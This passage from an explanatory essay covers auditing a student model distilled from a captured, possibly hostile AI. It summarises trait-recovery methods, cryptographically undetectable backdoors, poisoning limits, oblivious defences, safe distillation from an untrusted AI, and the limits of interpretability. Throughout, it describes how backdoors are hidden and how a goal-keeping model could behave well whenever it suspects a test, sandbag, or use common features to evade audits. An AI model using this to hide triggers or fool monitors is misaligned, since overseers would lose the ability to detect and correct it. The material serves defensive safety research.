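1. It replaces the instruction with 128 adjustable lists of numbers and trains those to predict the data.
2. It asks the model to repeat its instructions, which makes the model put the trained numbers into words.
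3. It builds the wording one sentence at a time, testing 64 candidates per round on 256 training examples and keeping the best four.

Across 20 runs covering four animals, 18 of the recovered instructions named the right animal. For the cat data, SALVE produced "a highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats". SALVE's instructions closed about three-quarters of the gap between the loss with no instruction and the loss with the true one. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini examples and scores from earlier attempts and asked it to propose instructions, it never named the animal in 20 runs.

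SALVE also found traits that students had failed to learn. Llama students barely changed after training on a biased teacher's numbers, but the recovered instructions still named the animal. When the researchers changed the training so that it worked more like learning an instruction, those students acquired the preference too. A holder could therefore use SALVE to detect a trait even if its first student shows no sign of it. In mixtures of biased and unbiased lists, SALVE identified the animal whenever the biased data was enough to affect the student.

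A captured model's aims, though, come from its weights, not from a hidden instruction. The closest test to this case used teachers biased by a steering vector, and SALVE was much less reliable there. In about a third of those runs, the search found wording that named the animal but returned more generic wording that fitted the data better. With a million chemistry solutions, the best short description might well be "You are a careful chemist", which doesn't mention the rival's materials.

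The method can work across model families. The researchers used one model to select ordinary human preference data that favoured flattery or malice, then ran SALVE on five models, four of them unrelated to the first. For almost all of them, at least one of three runs produced an instruction that clearly described the trait. Randomly selected data almost always produced generic instructions, so false alarms were rare, but the recovered text could include invented details, such as a passage about carbohydrates in an instruction about flattery.

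If an audit finds an inherited trait, distilling the student into another student may not remove it quickly. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked traits through chains of students that learned from one another and found that traits that had reached the first student faded slowly.

### Goals with a reason to hide

Nearly all of these audits tested for behaviour that researchers had planted through short, targeted training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small, fairly readable part of a network, so planted behaviour may be easier to find than goals that develop gradually over a long training run.

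The model in these tests that comes closest to having a real goal is a reconstruction of the one from Anthropic's auditing game. It has 52 behaviours that all serve one aim, which is to get high scores from reward models. Over 100 questions, its answers disclosed 16 of the behaviours with the introspection adapter and two without it, but never the aim. Those 16 disclosures would be enough reason for a holder to discard the student. But an auditor who fixed each behaviour separately could leave a model that still had the aim and no longer showed any of the known signs.

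The planted models also don't hide their behaviour strategically. Researchers trained them to deny it when asked, but most still show it in ordinary answers. A student that wanted to keep its goal would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. The trigger would then be the absence of a test, so *p* in the rare-trigger calculation would be zero however many questions the auditors asked. Taylor and colleagues point out that models that reason about sandbagging could be easier to catch than their own if the reasoning is visible, or harder if they adapt to the auditors' methods.

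A student may be easier to audit than its teacher, because to hide a goal well it would have to inherit both the goal and the habit of concealing it. The students that disclosed their teachers' quirks seem to have learned the quirks better than the habit of denying them, which supports Greenblatt's suggestion of questioning the student during training. But those quirks provide little evidence about a goal that the captured model had concealed through its own reasoning.

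The holder can at least measure how well its auditors detect inherited traits. It can plant harmless traits in some trusted teachers, distil each teacher into a student, and mix these students with clean ones without telling the auditors which are which. The auditors' results give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for students made with the same base model, prompts and training method as the real one. Auditors who miss half of the planted traits will probably do worse at finding a goal that nobody planted.

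## What interpretability would have to guarantee

How much a holder needs to know about a student depends on what it plans to do with it. Auditors who find half of all planted traits may be good enough if chemists will check every route the student suggests, but not if the student will run a laboratory by itself. The guarantees a holder might want range from a claim about one feature to a claim about every possible input:

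| Guarantee | What it asserts | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | This feature is what we say it is | Reading out a concept, or ranking answers with a probe |
| Search | The search would have found a goal of this kind | A student whose work people check |
| Trigger | Nothing in the student depends on an unexamined trigger | A student whose answers people use unchecked |
| Catastrophe | No input leads to catastrophe | A general student that acts as an agent |

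If the holder tests a hypothesis itself, interpretability has to guarantee almost nothing. New blood samples will show whether the Alzheimer's regression works, regardless of what is inside the model that suggested it. A machine-checked proof also needs no guarantee about the model that wrote it.

Ordinary experiments can support a label guarantee. Researchers predict which new inputs will activate a feature, then strengthen the feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic researchers amplified it, their model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

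A search guarantee is a claim about the auditors' method, which the holder can test by planting goals for them to find. If the auditors find all of 60 planted goals, the holder can be 95% confident that they would find at least 95% of such goals, because a method that finds fewer than 95% would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 60 (0.95⁶⁰ is 4.6%). The figure applies only to goals that resemble the planted ones.

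Trigger and catastrophe guarantees are much harder because they allow no exceptions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, so testing cannot cover them all. A catastrophe guarantee also has to cover honest mistakes, which can do as much damage as a hostile goal. Both guarantees would need some kind of proof, and computer scientists know a fair amount about when such proofs are possible.

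### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

A trigger guarantee may be impossible to obtain for a captured model even though the holder has all the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can guarantee approval of any application by making a tiny change, such as asking for $20,013 instead of $20,000.

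Suppose honest training produces a classifier *h*, which answers 1 or −1, and dishonest training produces a classifier *h̃* together with a key. The key lets its owner turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x*′ for which

*h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

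Goldwasser and colleagues constructed such backdoors in two ways. One works for any model, but the proof covers only people who can query the model without seeing inside it. It uses a digital signature, a stamp that anyone can check but only the owner of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its answer if part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Finding an input that activates the backdoor would require forging a signature.

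The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple model that passes its input through a large set of random waves and learns only how to combine the results. The attacker follows the training algorithm exactly but draws the supposedly random waves from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

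These backdoors also make it impossible to certify some honest models. Suppose an efficient test certifies a classifier only if no tiny change to the input can flip its answers. It must reject the backdoored classifier. Because it can't distinguish that classifier from an honest one, it must almost always reject the honest one too.

The existence of such backdoors doesn't mean that a captured language model probably has one. The construction that stays hidden even when the weights are inspected applies to much simpler models than the transformers behind today's language models, and an attacker has to plant it deliberately. But a captured model does come from a possible attacker. Retraining the model briefly may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature backdoors can be built to survive further training by gradient descent.

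### A cryptographic backdoor is hard to teach

All these constructions require control over the weights or over the randomness in training. A rival had that control over the captured model but not over the student, which the holder trains. The captured model can pass things on to the student only through the training examples, which is a serious restriction.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that examples alone can't install a backdoor whose trigger is cryptographically hard to work out. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if the input *x* is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker assembles a set *S* of inputs, with a bad response wherever *V*(*x*) is 1 and a normal response elsewhere, and trains a model on it. Now define

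*h*(*x*) = 1 if the model trained on *S* misbehaves on *x*, and 0 if it doesn't

If the backdoor works reliably, *h* is an accurate copy of *V*. The training was therefore a method for learning *V* from examples, and anyone with as many labelled examples could repeat it. So an efficient training procedure can't install a rule from examples if no efficient method can learn that rule from examples.

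Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two backdoors whose triggers had the same mathematical form but different kinds of secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger both rose with the number of examples. When the key was fully random, which makes learning the trigger as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

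Even if the rival wrote an undetectable backdoor directly into the captured model's weights, distillation can't pass that same backdoor on to the student. The student is trained only on good answers to some prompts and bad answers to others, from which it could learn at most a simpler condition for answering badly.

Simple conditions are still dangerous, as with the student that censored answers about Taiwan after ten examples. Under the theorem, the holder could reconstruct such a trigger if it had enough correctly labeled examples. In the experiments with "tq" as a trigger, it would need about 3,000 prompts with the 150 triggered ones marked. The holder has the prompts but doesn't know which answers are bad. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

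The proof also assumes that the secret influences training only by deciding which examples get the bad response. A captured model writes long answers, so in principle it could use a secret to choose its wording throughout them. The theorem doesn't cover that case, and subliminal learning is a reason to take it seriously. The holder can reduce this risk by having a trusted model reword the answers.

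### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A holder may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

Their method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the result, but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. Someone who wants to add 27 and 35 picks a random number, say 60, and asks three questions:

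1. What is 27 + 60? (87)
2. What is 35 − 60? (75, after going below zero and wrapping round)
3. What is 87 + 75? (62)

The random number cancels out, so 62 is also the answer to the original question. The program gets all three right about 61% of the time (0.85³). After many repeats with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct, even if the program always gets 27 + 35 wrong when someone asks directly.

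A backdoor corrupts the model's answers to particular questions chosen by the attacker. The same trick defeats it because the model is only ever asked random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved versions of this for cases where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. The proofs don't require access to the model's weights or assume anything about the model that its user can't check.

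These techniques assume a lot about the subject. The yield of a reaction isn't close to a linear function of the reagents, and nobody knows how to turn a question about one synthesis into random questions about others whose answers combine to give the right one. A captured model may contain some quantities that are simple enough, such as a measurement that changes almost linearly with temperature over a small range, but the holder could also find those without the model by taking a few measurements and fitting a line. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems.

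### Judging one input at a time

Checking each input as it arrives is easier than certifying a whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function *f* and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs, *x*\*, to be the trigger.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
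4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, and has to say which.

Without limits on computing time, the best chance of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

where Θ hides a constant and *d* is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The defender wins nearly always if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, so rare triggers are the easy case here. In ordinary testing they are the hard case.

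The winning strategy resembles distillation. The defender collects a small sample of the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer to the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, and if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer, the input is probably a trigger. The samples must be small enough that most of them contain no altered answers. If a backdoor alters one answer in a million, a sample of 200,000 contains no altered answer 82% of the time.

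A holder could try something similar by training several students on separate batches of the captured model's answers and flagging any question where the students agree with one another but not with the captured model. This would be an easy way to get a warning, but the theorem can't guarantee that it works. A network's VC dimension generally grows at least as fast as its number of parameters, so with 10 billion parameters the guarantee applies only if the backdoor alters far fewer than one input in 10 billion. The students will also disagree with the captured model on the answers the holder most wants, which are those that depend on knowledge the students failed to learn.

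A defender with limited time cannot use the vote in the original proof, because it takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples, the defence can be efficient too. But Christiano and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size. Their attacker starts with a function that looks random, changes its output at one input, and scrambles the program so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the changed version from the original.

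A neural network can compute anything such a circuit can, so no efficient method can reliably determine whether an arbitrary input to an arbitrary network is a trigger. This doesn't show that the networks people train are scrambled in that way. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though it could plausibly produce networks that are obscure in a looser sense. They add that a defender who knows how the function was made may do much better, and in their construction the original secret key would reveal the trigger. The holder knows how it made the student but not how the rival made the captured model, which is another reason to use the student and lock the captured model away.

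The closest thing to interpretability in this theory is a defence for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long chain of questions to single them out. Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and the backdoor affects fewer than one input in a trillion. The trigger must then reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random input gets that deep less than 0.1% of the time, so the defender can flag every input that does. This defence needs no training or sampling, because it examines how the tree reached its answer.

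Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic and would like to see more of them. The defence can't be extended to other kinds of program just by looking for inputs that put some part of the program into an unusual state. As a counterexample, they give a logical formula in which every part receives only common combinations of values, even when the input is the trigger. A neural network could plausibly hide a trigger in the same way, by using only features that are often active, and an auditor who looked for rarely used parts would then miss it.

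None of this works unless the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, adding a backdoor would be no different in principle from removing one, and the defender could do no better than guess. A rival that wants to do damage would choose the trigger carefully. So might a model that behaves well only while it believes it is in training, the case that led Christiano and colleagues to study backdoors.

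### Getting the untrusted model to help

The defender in that game works alone, but in Westover's *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* (2025), the defender can also question an AI that has unlimited computing power and may be hostile. The defender wants to know a function *g*, such as whether each of many reactions will work, and can find its value for chosen inputs during a testing period. The AI supplies a function *f* that it claims equals *g*. The defender must then flag a randomly picked input *x*\* if *f* is wrong there, but may flag at most 1% of inputs if the AI has been honest.

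Inputs are *n* bits long, and *g* belongs to a known class of functions that *n*² bits are enough to describe. Westover proved that for large enough *n* the person can succeed more than 98% of the time, by the following procedure:

1. The person finds the value of *g* for *n*³ random inputs.
2. Let *B* be the set of all functions in the class that match every one of those values. The AI states how many functions *B* contains and proves it.
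3. For each new input, the AI must prove that nearly all functions in *B* give the same answer as *f*. The person flags the input if the AI fails.

The proofs are interactive, which means that the person asks random follow-up questions that would expose a false claim with near certainty, however clever the AI is. The rest is counting. A function that is wrong on at least one input in *n* matches all *n*³ values with probability at most

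(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*³) ≈ e^(−*n*²)

and the class contains at most 2^(*n*²) functions. The chance that any such function gets into *B* is therefore at most about (2/e)^(*n*²), which is tiny. So nearly every function in *B* is right about nearly every input. If *f* is wrong at a random *x*\*, nearly all of *B* will contradict it there, and the AI can't prove otherwise.

This is the strongest result of its kind for someone who holds an untrusted model, because the guarantee holds even if the model is hostile. But a captured model breaks several of the assumptions Westover states. The AI has to supply a proof for every input once *f* is in use, so the holder would have to keep running the captured model. The flaw must also be in a random place, while a hostile model would put it where it did the most harm. The result covers only a single bad input, though Westover thinks extending it to several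 may be easy.

The computation is far beyond any real AI. With the bounds in the proof, *n* has to be at least 10,000 before the false-alarm rate falls to 1%. The holder would then need a trillion measurements, and the AI would have to count functions in a class with up to 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ members. The theorem shows that people can in principle get trustworthy work out of a hostile AI, but it doesn't give the holder a practical procedure.

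### What people can prove about real networks

Proofs about working networks so far cover narrow properties. One technique, randomised smoothing, runs a network on many copies of an input with random noise added and takes a vote on the answer. It guarantees that small changes to the input won't alter the result. This helps against accidental weaknesses, but Goldwasser and colleagues explained in 2024 why it fails against a backdoor. An attacker who wants a wrong answer for one input can also corrupt the answers for all nearby inputs, so the vote will be wrong too.

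For language models, *Shh, don’t say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) aims to guarantee that a model stays on its permitted subject. A guarantee of this kind can come from a small second model that has learned only from text on that subject. Let *G*(*y*) be the probability this small model gives to a text *y* without seeing the user's prompt. The system releases an answer *y* only if the main model's probability for it is at most *c* × *G*(*y*), for some fixed number *c*. Then for every prompt

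probability of releasing *y* on one attempt ≤ *c* × *G*(*y*)

If the small model gives a passage of malicious code a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and *c* is 10²⁰, no prompt can make the system release that passage with a probability above 10⁻⁴⁰ per attempt.

This method covers every input, as a guarantee against catastrophe must, and does not require understanding the main model. A holder could use it to restrict a chemistry student model to chemistry. But a synthesis route that needlessly depends on the rival's materials is still chemistry, so the small model would rate it as ordinary.

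AI can already write proofs millions of lines long, so writing the proof may not be the main obstacle. The holder of a captured model lacks a precise statement to prove. For ordinary software, a statement like "This program never reads memory outside its own" has an exact meaning at every step of the program. But nobody has defined a goal, let alone a hostile one, in terms of a network's weights and activations, so "This network has no hostile goal" has no exact meaning yet. Even an AI that could prove anything provable would need someone to write that definition, and if the definition left out some kind of goal, the proof wouldn't rule it out.

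A holder can write down some substitutes, such as "the student never recommends a material that only the rival sells", but a program could check every answer for that, so the holder wouldn't need a proof about the network. Proofs would be most useful for harm that no single answer reveals, such as a slight bias across thousands of routes, or advice that causes damage only once someone acts on it. The absence of such harm is also the hardest property to state, since it depends on what happens outside the computer. Westover hopes that a modest standard such as behaving acceptably has a fairly simple description, even if human values as a whole don't, but nobody has yet produced a description that a proof could use.

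### How much of a network current tools explain

Without a proof, a holder could try to get a trigger guarantee by understanding the student so completely that no unexplained part could hide a trigger. Current tools are far from this. According to Amodei, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found about 3% of the model's concepts at best.

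Listing features also doesn't explain how the model uses them. To find out, researchers trace circuits, which are groups of features that work together. When one model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand when Amodei wrote, and they expected a single model to contain millions.

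Near-complete understanding may not be enough either, because a harmful disposition can be encoded in relatively few numbers. A single steering vector made a model answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and a low-rank correction to one large weight matrix can consist of as few as 64,000 numbers. If researchers accounted for 99% of the weights in a student with 10 billion parameters, the remaining 100 million could hold more than 1,500 corrections of that size. The holder can reduce the problem by studying only what distillation changed, but training on a million worked solutions changes a great deal in the student.

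Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has given up on fully understanding a model. In *Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that the idea "hasn't really panned out". Nanda thinks networks are too messy and sees no realistic way to explain so much of one that the remainder is too small to contain deception.

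### Amodei's optimism and Nanda's doubts

Amodei has been the most prominent optimist about interpretability. In a 2025 essay, Amodei compared the goal to a medical scan with a high chance of finding many kinds of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Amodei would "bet strongly" on having such a scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also warned that very powerful AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

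Amodei's more recent essays put greater weight on that warning. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that AI progress has sped up drastically since the summer and that developers should slow down so that safety work can keep up. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, partly because models are now capable enough to be worth studying. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) argues that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. It also says that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

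In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that current lines of research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, by interpretability or any other means, but still thinks interpretability is worth investing in as one layer of defence among several. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda praised probes as a simple, boring technique that works, and said that if developers get the early stages right, they can be "pretty confident" that a system isn't sabotaging them. A later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how Nanda's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on safety problems in today's models, where it can measure whether a method helps.

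The two disagree about how far the field will get, but they are also partly talking about different guarantees. A scan that finds most problems would give a holder a search guarantee, and Nanda has said nothing that rules this out for a student about as capable as today's models. Nanda objects to treating such a scan as proof that nothing was missed. Amodei doesn't claim it would be proof, and the results on undetectable backdoors suggest it couldn't be for a model from a hostile developer. The company Amodei runs sells AI models and has invested heavily in interpretability, so it has an interest in the optimistic view. Nanda's doubts carry some extra weight because he spent years on the more ambitious programme.

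Nanda's layered approach can still reduce the risk a good deal. If three checks each miss 30% of hidden goals and fail independently, together they miss only 2.7%. In practice their failures will be related. A student that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass every behavioural check, and one whose goal uses only common features could pass several checks of its activations. The holder can estimate how much the failures overlap by running all the checks on the same planted goals, but cannot measure this for a goal that developed by itself.
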